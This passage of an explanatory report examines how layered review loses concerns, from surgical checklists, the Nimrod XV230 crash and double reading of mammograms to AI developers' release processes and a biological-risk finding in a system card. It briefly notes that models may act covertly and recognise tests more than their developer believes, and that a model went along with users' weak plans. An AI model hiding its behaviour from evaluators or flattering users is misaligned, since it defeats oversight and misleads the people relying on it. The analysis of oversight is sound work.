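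The nurses had practical reasons for doing this. All three pauses were recorded on one page of the patient's electronic record, although they could be hours apart. A nurse who waited until the end of a long operation had to go back to that page while the team was clearing the room for the next patient. If she forgot, the hospital might send the record back as an error weeks later. The error report went to the nurse who had finished the record, even if a colleague had been on duty during the pause, and by then she could hardly remember what had happened. Some nurses also expected a hostile response if they questioned a surgeon.

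Nurses could tick "no", but the form highlighted "yes" in red, and most didn't see "no" as a real option. Some believed they couldn't complete the record without ticking "yes". The hospital wanted every record complete. The provincial health ministry asked only for the percentage of operations in which teams had used the checklist, and nobody audited that figure. As a downstream reviewer, the ministry relied on ticks from nurses who sometimes hadn't been in the room.

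Facey and colleagues studied one hospital to understand a process in depth, so their account can't show how common the practice is. But it shows how a hospital can report full compliance without anyone setting out to deceive the ministry.

### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that the checklist works, but many hospitals don't really use it. The hospitals in the 2009 study had local leaders and visits from the researchers, whereas Ontario had a government order and a reporting target. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the 2009 study, makes a similar argument in *Checking In On the Checklist*, a report by supporters of the checklist. He says the checklist succeeds only when teams are committed to it.

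Supporters can explain away any disappointing result by saying that the hospital didn't use the checklist properly. To support this claim, they need evidence of how teams used it that doesn't depend on how patients fared. The observational studies provide some, but Facey and colleagues watched operations between 2017 and 2019, years after the period Urbach and colleagues studied.

Some researchers have found fewer complications where teams complete more of the checklist, but easier operations could explain both the fuller checklists and the better outcomes. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a recent audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff left the checklist blank for 38% of emergency operations. Emergency patients are often sicker, so they could do worse even if the missing checklist made no difference. To account for such differences, Mayer,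 Sevdalis and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk when they compared completion with outcomes in 6,714 patients in *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, but this adjustment can't remove every difference between calm and rushed operations.

Critics of the favourable studies point out that most of them, including the main I-PASS study, have no randomised comparison. Haynes and colleagues anticipated this criticism, arguing that their study took less than a year, too short for ordinary progress to produce such a large change. They also found that changes in the mix of patients did not explain the result and that having an observer in the room did not affect it. The criticism applies to the Ontario study too, because a before-and-after study can miss a real benefit if something else gets worse at the same time. The trial by Haugen and colleagues addresses part of the criticism, although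 surgeons in such a trial still know when they are using the checklist and may be more careful as a result.

The checklist may also have a real but small effect on deaths, at least in hospitals that already carry out most of the steps. At the four high-income hospitals in the 2009 study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.18). Deaths after surgery are so rare that a study must be very large to detect a modest improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual significance level, a before-and-after study needs roughly

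*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

patients in each period. For a fall from 0.9% to 0.6%, this is about 13,000. For a fall of one tenth, from 0.9% to 0.81%, it is about 164,000. The four high-income hospitals had about 1,900 patients before the checklist and 2,000 after it. So "no significant fall in deaths" can mean that the checklist saved nobody, or that it saved too few people for the study to tell.

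Complications at those same four hospitals fell by almost a third, from 10.3% to 7.1%, which is the main evidence against a small effect. The drop was very unlikely to be chance, but a trend or a change in staff behaviour could have contributed to that fall too.

All three explanations may be partly right. Poor use of the checklist is the best documented, since observers in several countries have seen it directly. But nobody has shown that it accounts for the Ontario result. The benefit is easiest to believe where hospitals were skipping basic steps. At the four lower-income hospitals, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%, and timely antibiotics plausibly explain some of that improvement.

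### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent publications have not settled the dispute, and several again focus on whether teams complete the checklist. *Beyond compliance*, a 2025 review, combined 13 observational studies (17,867 participants) to examine how fully teams use the checklist and what hinders them. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* is another before-and-after study, of a Croatian hospital's attempt to raise compliance, and cites the 2009 results as evidence of the checklist's benefit. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a 2025 review of the checklist in poorer countries, is favourable, but it is a narrative review and adds no new trial.

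In *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries*, Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi (2026) reviewed randomised trials of ways to prevent deaths after surgery, but describe evidence-based interventions as limited. Their review covers all such interventions, so this conclusion is not specific to checklists.

### When people say what worries them

These studies mostly count completed items or injured patients, which doesn't show how many open concerns anyone voiced. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) notes that few publications describe how teams complete the checklist. So any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

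On the checklist, the anaesthetist's general concerns come up only at the time out, when the patient is normally already under the anaesthetic. The prompts at the sign in, while the patient is awake, are mostly about specific facts such as allergies. A good anaesthetist would have mentioned the chest pain earlier, but if she relies on the checklist to prompt her, the man will already be asleep when she raises it. Stopping then means waking him for nothing if the doubt proves unfounded, so she may feel she needs a stronger case than she would have needed an hour before.

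People also have to be present and listening. Observers of 565 time outs at five English hospitals found that someone was missing in more than 40% of cases, and that teams failed to pause or concentrate in more than 70%. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist; Systematic Review* found that teams confirmed the patient's identity and procedure over 90% of the time but checked who was in the team much less often. Introductions might help because a nurse might find it easier to interrupt a surgeon who has just learned her name.

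It is less clear who should lead the checklist. The English observers found that teams carried it out better when the surgeon led. A children's hospital in Texas gave the job to a nurse instead. According to ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, the hospital's researchers thought that a surgeon leading the checklist would reinforce the hierarchy and could discourage others from raising concerns. The hospital raised adherence from 30% to 96%, but *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) describes several changes made together, so the nurse's role may not have been the reason. Both groups could be right if surgeons are better at making everyone stop but people find it easier to disagree when a nurse leads. Adherence figures don't measure how many doubts each arrangement brings out.

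More conversation doesn't necessarily wear surgical teams out. *No signs of check-list fatigue* reports that briefings before surgery improved when three Swiss hospitals added a short briefing during surgery. This was another before-and-after comparison, and it measured the quality of the briefings, not patient outcomes.

On this evidence, a checklist seems most likely to bring out an open concern if the person with the concern is in the room, the team has stopped to listen, and postponing the operation is still realistic. A concern voiced at the sign out can also go with the patient to the ward, where staff could pass it on using a handoff format like I-PASS. In the UK study of 294 operations, however, teams attempted a sign out only 26 times.

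A checklist certifies that no concern exists when the form has only a box for "reviewed" and the person filling it in gets into trouble for leaving it empty. Facey and colleagues suggest that hospitals decide whether each checklist is meant to jog people's memories or start a conversation before writing its items. A tick is a reasonable record of a sponge count, but it doesn't record what people said in a discussion. At the hospital they studied, a nurse might have ticked the box before the patient was asleep, so the form would have looked the same even if an anaesthetist had described a patient's chest pain in detail at the time out.

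## When does another layer of review add safety?

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Its crew got warnings of fire and smoke eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot duct.

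By then, two organisations had signed off a third's review of the Nimrod's hazards. The review was part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. After the crash, the Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in 2009.

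According to the report's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, because the fire hazard from the hot duct (H73) was in both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly, and it deliberately did not disclose how much was still open.

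The Ministry's team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Both relied on BAE Systems to have finished its analysis, but the reports showed that it had not. The Ministry's team may also have taken QinetiQ's approval as proof that an outsider had checked the reports, and QinetiQ may have expected its client to read what it had paid for. That would be natural, but it is a guess. Haddon-Cave did find that QinetiQ never clarified its role, so nobody had settled what its approval covered. He also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

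The case largely meets the test for a lost concern. BAE Systems had recorded the unfinished analysis before the accident, the sign-off went ahead, and the aircraft kept flying. But a later reviewer did reach the right hazard, H73, and misjudged it. After the handover, the Ministry's team classified the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, but nobody considered what this meant for the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

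An audit might have added little. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complains that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the handover meeting took place and that the right organisations approved the work. He says the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

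### How the organisations responded

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the report came out, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised "unreservedly". The statement did not address the finding that the company had deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. In another statement, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, the company said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". This claim had some basis, because much of the wreckage had disappeared, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel.

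QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it. Irwin Mitchell's *New air safety body to be launched* reports that the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for his department's part in failing to prevent the deaths.

The dispute with BAE Systems continued. Haddon-Cave said in a news report archived by News Sniffer that the company had been "in denial" throughout his review. Three weeks after the review was published, Campaign Against Arms Trade issued a press release headlined *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009).

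### Three reviewers on paper

Someone who heard that three organisations had been involved might have felt much safer than if there had been one. That would be justified if the reviewers missed defects independently of each other. If each reviewer catches 80% of defects, a defect has a 20% chance of getting past one reviewer, but only a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, chance of getting past three independent ones.

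Suppose the second and third reviewers examine the evidence only one time in ten, and otherwise approve whatever the first has approved. Each catches 80% of defects when they examine the evidence, so they catch 8% overall and miss 92%. The chain misses 0.2 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.169, or about 17% of defects, compared with 20% for one reviewer alone.

A downstream reviewer mainly wants to know how likely it is that something with three approvals is still defective. If *d* is the share of designs that start with a defect and *m* is the share of defects that the chain misses, and if reviewers never reject a sound design, this probability is

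*dm / (dm + 1 − d)*.

The table uses *d* = 10%.

| Review | Defects missed | Chance that an approved design is defective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% | 2.2% |
| Three who always examine the evidence | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| Three, but the second and third examine it one time in ten | 17% | 1.8% |

Anyone who sees three signatures and assumes that three people examined the evidence will think the risk is 0.09% when it is 1.8%, about twenty times as high. The extra signatures make the design only slightly safer, but they could persuade someone to skip a test or fly the aircraft for another ten years.

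Perhaps it is unfair to assume that the first reviewer stays diligent while the others slacken. A first reviewer who knows that two more people will look at the work may also relax. If all three slacken equally and each catches a share *c* of defects, they do better than one diligent reviewer only when

(1 − *c*)³ < 0.2,

which means that *c* has to be above about 41.5%. They can all become much less careful before the chain is worse than a single reviewer, which is a real argument for redundancy. But the organisation is then paying three people to do the work of one. With ten reviewers, each would need to catch only about 15% of defects to match one good reviewer, so a long chain can look respectable while every person in it is doing very little.

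### Defects that everyone misses

The calculation also assumed that a defect one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the others. Reviewers who trained together, use the same software or read the same summary will tend to miss the same things. Suppose that a tenth of all defects are of a kind that none of the three can recognise. To catch 80% overall, each must catch about 89% of the rest. Together they miss

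0.1 + 0.9 × (0.111)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10% of defects, even if all three work hard and never look at each other's verdicts. A hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't get the figure below 10%. One reviewer with different training might, even if she were worse than the others at finding ordinary defects. On Columbia, a second tile expert would have been less useful than somebody who knew the panels on the leading edge.

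Real reviewers also reject some sound designs, and they reject more of them as an organisation adds layers. If each of three independent reviewers rejects 5% of sound designs, together they reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. After several false alarms, an organisation may start pressing its reviewers to object less often, and then they will catch fewer defects too.

### Information cascades

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks less because checking takes effort. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a different problem, in which everyone gets some evidence of their own without effort and sees earlier people's decisions but not the reasons for them. At some point it becomes rational for a person to ignore their own evidence and copy the others. Everyone after that person is in the same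 position and copies too, which is called an *information cascade*.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested this with students. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Each student in turn privately saw one ball drawn from it, then guessed aloud which urn it was. Students earned money for a correct guess.

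Say that the first two students both guess "light". The third can infer that each of them saw a light ball, but she draws a dark one. She now has evidence of two light balls and one dark, so the chance that this is the mostly light urn is

(⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓) / (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅔) = ⅔.

She should guess "light" despite her own draw. The fourth student knows that she would have said "light" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess and faces the same choice. Twenty people in a row could say "light" on the evidence of only two balls. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them possible, and some of these cascades were wrong.

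The student who says "light" while holding a dark ball is reasoning soundly. But her dark ball was useful information for the people after her, and they couldn't learn about it from her guess. An open concern was lost, even though no one shortened a memo or hid anything.

We can work out how much accuracy this loses by taking the students in pairs. A cascade starts if both students in a pair see the same colour; otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Both see the urn's majority colour with probability 4/9, and both see the other colour with probability 1/9. So four cascades in five are right, and adding more people to the line hardly changes this. If 21 students instead showed each other their balls and went with the majority, they would be right about 94% of the time, compared with about 80% for 21 students in a line with the same evidence and skill.

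So in layered review, a reviewer who passes on "cleared, but my own test came out slightly wrong" helps the next person more than one who passes on just "cleared". An outside evaluator of an AI model would have the same problem as the third student if the developer sent only its conclusions.

The students lost the same amount whichever way they were wrong, but for safety reviewers an accident is usually far worse than a delay. If the third student were a reviewer and the dark ball a sign of danger, she would put the chance of danger at one in three, so she should stop the project if an accident would be more than twice as bad as a needless delay. This difference in stakes protects a chain of reviews for a while. But if a dark ball would have made her stop the project, the next reviewer can infer from her approval that she didn't draw one. After enough such approvals, a reviewer will reasonably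 approve the project despite a doubt of the same size.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also point out that a little new public information can overturn a cascade, because everyone knows how little evidence it rests on. Reviewers in an organisation may not know how little evidence is behind earlier approvals, and may think four signatures mean there were four examinations.

### Sagan on redundancy

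After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people proposed putting more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Another layer of review can add a new way to fail, just as each extra guard is one more person who might help a thief. An added reviewer is unlikely to be a saboteur, but can still do damage, for example by editing out a caveat or by delaying the decision until nobody has time to act on it.

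Another is *social shirking*, where people do less because they expect somebody else to do the work. Pearson, the internal reviewer at Exova, left the external walls to Ashton in this way. The arithmetic above used a fixed number for slackening, but Sagan's point implies that it depends on the number of reviewers. Adding a fourth reviewer after a missed defect might make the other three less careful.

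Sagan's remaining reason is *overcompensation*. People who believe they have extra protection take bigger risks, as did those who counted on Challenger's second O-ring as a backup. Similarly, an organisation with three layers of review might accept tighter schedules or thinner margins than it would with one. If it takes twice the risk, its reviews must miss half as many defects for it to be as safe as before.

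Sagan describes ways that redundancy can backfire, but he does not show that it usually does. Whether these risks outweigh the benefit of another reviewer has to be settled case by case, preferably with data. Nuclear theft is too rare to provide much data, but hospitals give drugs thousands of times a day, so they can provide more.

### Second checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse works out the dose alone and then compares answers with the first. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares her answer beforehand, perhaps by holding up a syringe and saying, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?"

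*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double checking works. It rated three of the studies as good. One of these found fewer errors with double checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether the checks were independent or primed and how they distinguished the two.

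Westbrook and colleagues (2021) did make that distinction in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses.

| What the nurses did when the rule required a double check | Doses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
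| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| No check, or an incomplete one | 231 | 6.5% |

These nurses checked independently about one time in a hundred, compared with one in ten for the reviewers in the invented example. Where double checking was required, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. A moderate benefit is still possible, partly because so few doses went without a double check that there was little to compare with. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of nursing time for every 1,000 doses.

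The study provides almost no evidence on whether independent double checks work, because 36 doses are far too few. It does show that a hospital can require a second check on every risky dose and still have only about one in a hundred checked independently. Nurses will find it hard not to mention the answer when they have to find a busy colleague, explain which patient it is and get back before the next dose is due.

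The hospital let nurses decide whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they checked about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower with these voluntary checks. Perhaps nurses who ask for help when they're unsure get a more attentive check than nurses who are following a rule. Or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations, but the first would fit Sagan's worry, since a colleague asked for a specific reason is less likely to assume that the real checking happened elsewhere.

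### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening offers better evidence that a second reviewer can help. In Britain and much of Europe, two readers examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to call her back for more tests. In many programmes, a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, a step called *arbitration*.

Taylor and Potts (2008) combined studies that compared a single mammogram reader with double reading and arbitration, in which a third person reviews the disputed cases. Double reading with arbitration found an estimated 2% to 15% more cancers and called back slightly fewer women. The third person dismissed many of the disputed cases, which avoided the increase in false alarms that more reviewers normally bring.

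The gain is smaller than simple arithmetic predicts. If each reader independently caught 80% of cancers, two would catch 96%, a fifth more than one. But some cancers are probably hard for any reader to see, so both readers tend to miss them, and arbitration may dismiss a few real cancers along with the false alarms.

Screening differs from the Nimrod sign-off in several ways that probably matter. Each reader gets the image itself, whereas QinetiQ approved a conclusion without opening the reports. Both readers answer the same narrow question about the same image, so it is clear what the second opinion covers. If they disagree, the case automatically goes to someone else, so nobody needs the courage to raise it. Screening programmes also find out later which women had cancer, so they can notice if a reader is missing too many cases. A reviewer of aircraft hazards may never learn which approvals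 were wrong.

Even so, the readers aren't always independent. At some English centres, the second reader can see what the first decided. Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, checked whether this mattered, using records of about 1.1 million women at 43 centres. If the first reader had called a woman back, the second was more likely to do the same when the decision was visible. Centres where the second reader couldn't see the decision called back fewer women overall, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The centres may have differed in other ways, so hiding the decision may not have been the cause.

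Here the copying led to more caution, because when a second reader went along with a false alarm, the case skipped the arbitration that might have corrected it. Seeing an earlier verdict therefore doesn't always make reviewers complacent. In screening, it seems to have removed some, but not all, of the second reading's value.

More recent trials have tested whether every image needs two human readers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which software first scored each image for risk. In the software group, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. The extra cancers could just be harmless ones found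 earlier, but follow-up results published in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

The software may help because it misses different cancers than a second radiologist would, or because it shows radiologists which images to spend more time on. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the radiologists could see the software's scores and marks while they read, so they weren't checking its work independently.

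## Who signs off an AI model, and what reaches the people who decide?

Both readers of a mammogram look at the image, but the executives who decide whether to release an AI model depend much more on what others have written about it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, each decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. Each has published a framework for judging the most serious risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

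### OpenAI's advisers and leaders

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The safeguards a model needs therefore depend on how OpenAI classifies it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the Board oversees these decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews two reports, one about the safeguards. It then judges how much risk remains and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

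Testing results therefore become a report, then a recommendation, before the leadership decides. A caveat could disappear at either step. OpenAI's outline of these roles covers only the group's joint recommendation, not what happens if one member disagrees with it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote at the time that its earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats analysing a risk and deciding whether to accept it as separate steps, so readers can at least ask who did each.

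OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, reports that OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups. If that is right, the team also needed to hand over its unfinished questions, but an outsider can't tell from the framework whether it did.

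Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. This could make them take a concern more seriously, but only if someone has told them about it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Since the company rewrote the policy in February, its main document has been a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, in these steps:

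1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
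4. They share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors.

Staff criticism is therefore supposed to reach the executives alongside the conclusion it criticises, and then the directors. The directors in the cold-room example had no such arrangement. It works best if the comments are passed up in full, but the policy doesn't rule out condensing them. It also doesn't require the executives to answer comments in writing.

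The Board and the trustees normally hear about a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. They have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

These steps apply to Risk Reports, but Anthropic can release several models between reports. Each release comes with a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions based on the company's risk assessments, but the policy has no rule for passing staff objections about a system card to the Board.

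Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they want. They can send the report to an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the Board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. An update published in March 2026 let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). However, an open concern often isn't a breach. For example, a biologist who thinks a test was too easy has no breach to report if the company ran the test as planned.

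### A biological weapons finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that it was below the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace the rare, world-leading specialist that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons of these kinds.

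The card's executive summary supports the CB-2 judgement by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This wording leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the other weaknesses. Readers also need the evidence on Mythos 5.1 to judge the comparison. That evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published three weeks earlier.

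| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Version tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts worked out attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4 | Mostly an earlier one | The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it 4, the level of a world-leading expert. |
| Five teams planned a defence against an engineered crop disease, two of them with a plant disease specialist | Mostly an earlier one | Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. |
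| Predicting how RNA sequences would score in an experiment, and designing better ones | Final | Above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people at prediction, and above the 75th at design. |
| Predicting which altered virus shells would assemble | Final | Better than a simple use of a specialised protein model. |

Some of this evidence suggests the model could be dangerous. The model exceeded the levels Anthropic had set as notable on the RNA and virus-shell tests. Frontier Design Group, which ran the crop exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

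Anthropic's judgement that the model was below CB-2 therefore depends on the weaknesses people observed in it. The model rarely produced new ideas. It went along with a user's weak plan and made it sound more promising than it was. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it proposed laboratory work that ignored the space and staff available. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. These weaknesses are a sensible reason to doubt that it could replace an expert. But no formula combines these observations with the high test scores, so a reader has to trust that Anthropic's experts weighed them properly.

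### Which version did the experts test?

In the Mythos 5.1 card's summary of findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot, the finished version of the model. Two pages later, it explains that several results came from an earlier version with the harmlessness safeguards removed. The finished model might have refused some questions, which would have made it look less capable than it was.

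The experts tested an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the released model. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 because of those weaknesses, so the released model could be closer to the threshold. Anthropic says that it readily saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence.

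This caveat appears in the biology section's conclusions. Someone who reads only the executive summary will learn that Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty", but not that the version is one of the reasons. Someone who reads the summary of findings will get the version wrong.

The wording also became firmer over the summer. In *Claude Fable 5*, the card for the previous generation, Anthropic called its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For Mythos 5.1 it had "some uncertainty". The executive summary for Opus 5.5 has no such phrase in its paragraph on chemical and biological risks, although the conclusion there relies on the comparison with Mythos 5.1. Someone may have left the phrase out only to shorten the paragraph, which is how the cold-room caveats started to disappear, so its absence doesn't mean that anyone at Anthropic had become more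 certain.

### From the system card to the news

The opening of Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions the safeguards and the outside testers but not the CB-2 finding. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* then reported that the model's biology capabilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5.1, which it called Anthropic's "most safeguarded system". But Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users and has looser safeguards than Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model.

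The newspaper reported that Opus 5.5 has the same protections as Fable 5.1, which is probably more useful to most readers than the name of a threshold. But they couldn't tell from the article that experts had disagreed about how helpful Mythos 5.1 was, or that most of the experts had tested a different version.

Summaries can also make a risk sound worse. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the Fable 5 card, where the risk from misaligned models was given as "low" instead of "very low", as in the detailed section. Anyone could have found that mistake by comparing the two pages, but a caveat missing from the whole document is much harder to notice.

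### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic shows the individual experts' scores for the biology finding and explains what each number means. It rightly withholds the attack scenarios and the experts' full reports, since a good enough scenario would help an attacker. But without them, an outside biologist can't check whether the chemist who gave the model 0 was right or had asked it poor questions.

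Another finding was that Mythos 5.1 had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI research, but the public sees less of the evidence for it. Anthropic relies partly on internal measures of this pace, many of which it removed from the public version of its August Risk Report. It no longer gives much weight to its automated tests of research skill, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. When judging whether the model could replace its researchers, Anthropic gives most weight to the researchers' experience of working with the model.

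Inside the company, at least 200 employees can check more because they receive the complete Risk Report. Before July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This precaution is reasonable, but it means fewer people can notice when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

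Readers can see some of the doubts about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that models are better at acting covertly, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The overall assessment in the executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 card is that the risk is "low", up from "very low".

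### What outside evaluators see

The announcement of Opus 5.5 names Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, as outside evaluators who tested it before release. The card for Mythos 5.1 describes narrower roles for both than a reader might assume from such a list. Frontier Design worked on the crop disease exercise, and METR tested the model's ability to do AI research. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied the RNA and virus-shell tests and graded the RNA results.

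These organisations worked with the model or its answers, so they saw evidence and not just Anthropic's conclusions. In that respect they did better than QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. But the biology section doesn't credit any of them with reviewing the CB-2 judgement as a whole. METR's findings on AI research were consistent with Anthropic's, but this adds nothing to the case about weapons.

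The Anthropic policy also describes a fuller external review. Reviewers would receive a private copy of the Risk Report with few or no redactions, and would publish any disagreements with its reasoning. They could not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on it and similar companies. They would be reading Anthropic's account of the tests, so they might not notice if the drafters had left something out. But they could ask follow-up questions and would see much more than the public does.

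Anthropic has to arrange this review only if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one model in the report is "highly capable", meaning it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The second is that the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar".

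Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed that bar. If it wrongly concludes that a model has not, it doesn't have to get the external review that might have caught the mistake. As a partial remedy, the trustees have been able to request an external review in other cases since April 2026. They must also approve the choice of reviewers. To request reviews when they are needed, the trustees have to suspect that something is wrong, and the staff comments they receive with each Risk Report may help with that.

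External reviewers may also finish too late to influence the decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the Board and trustees, and asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the Board receives the report, and after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the Board and trustees consider the report.

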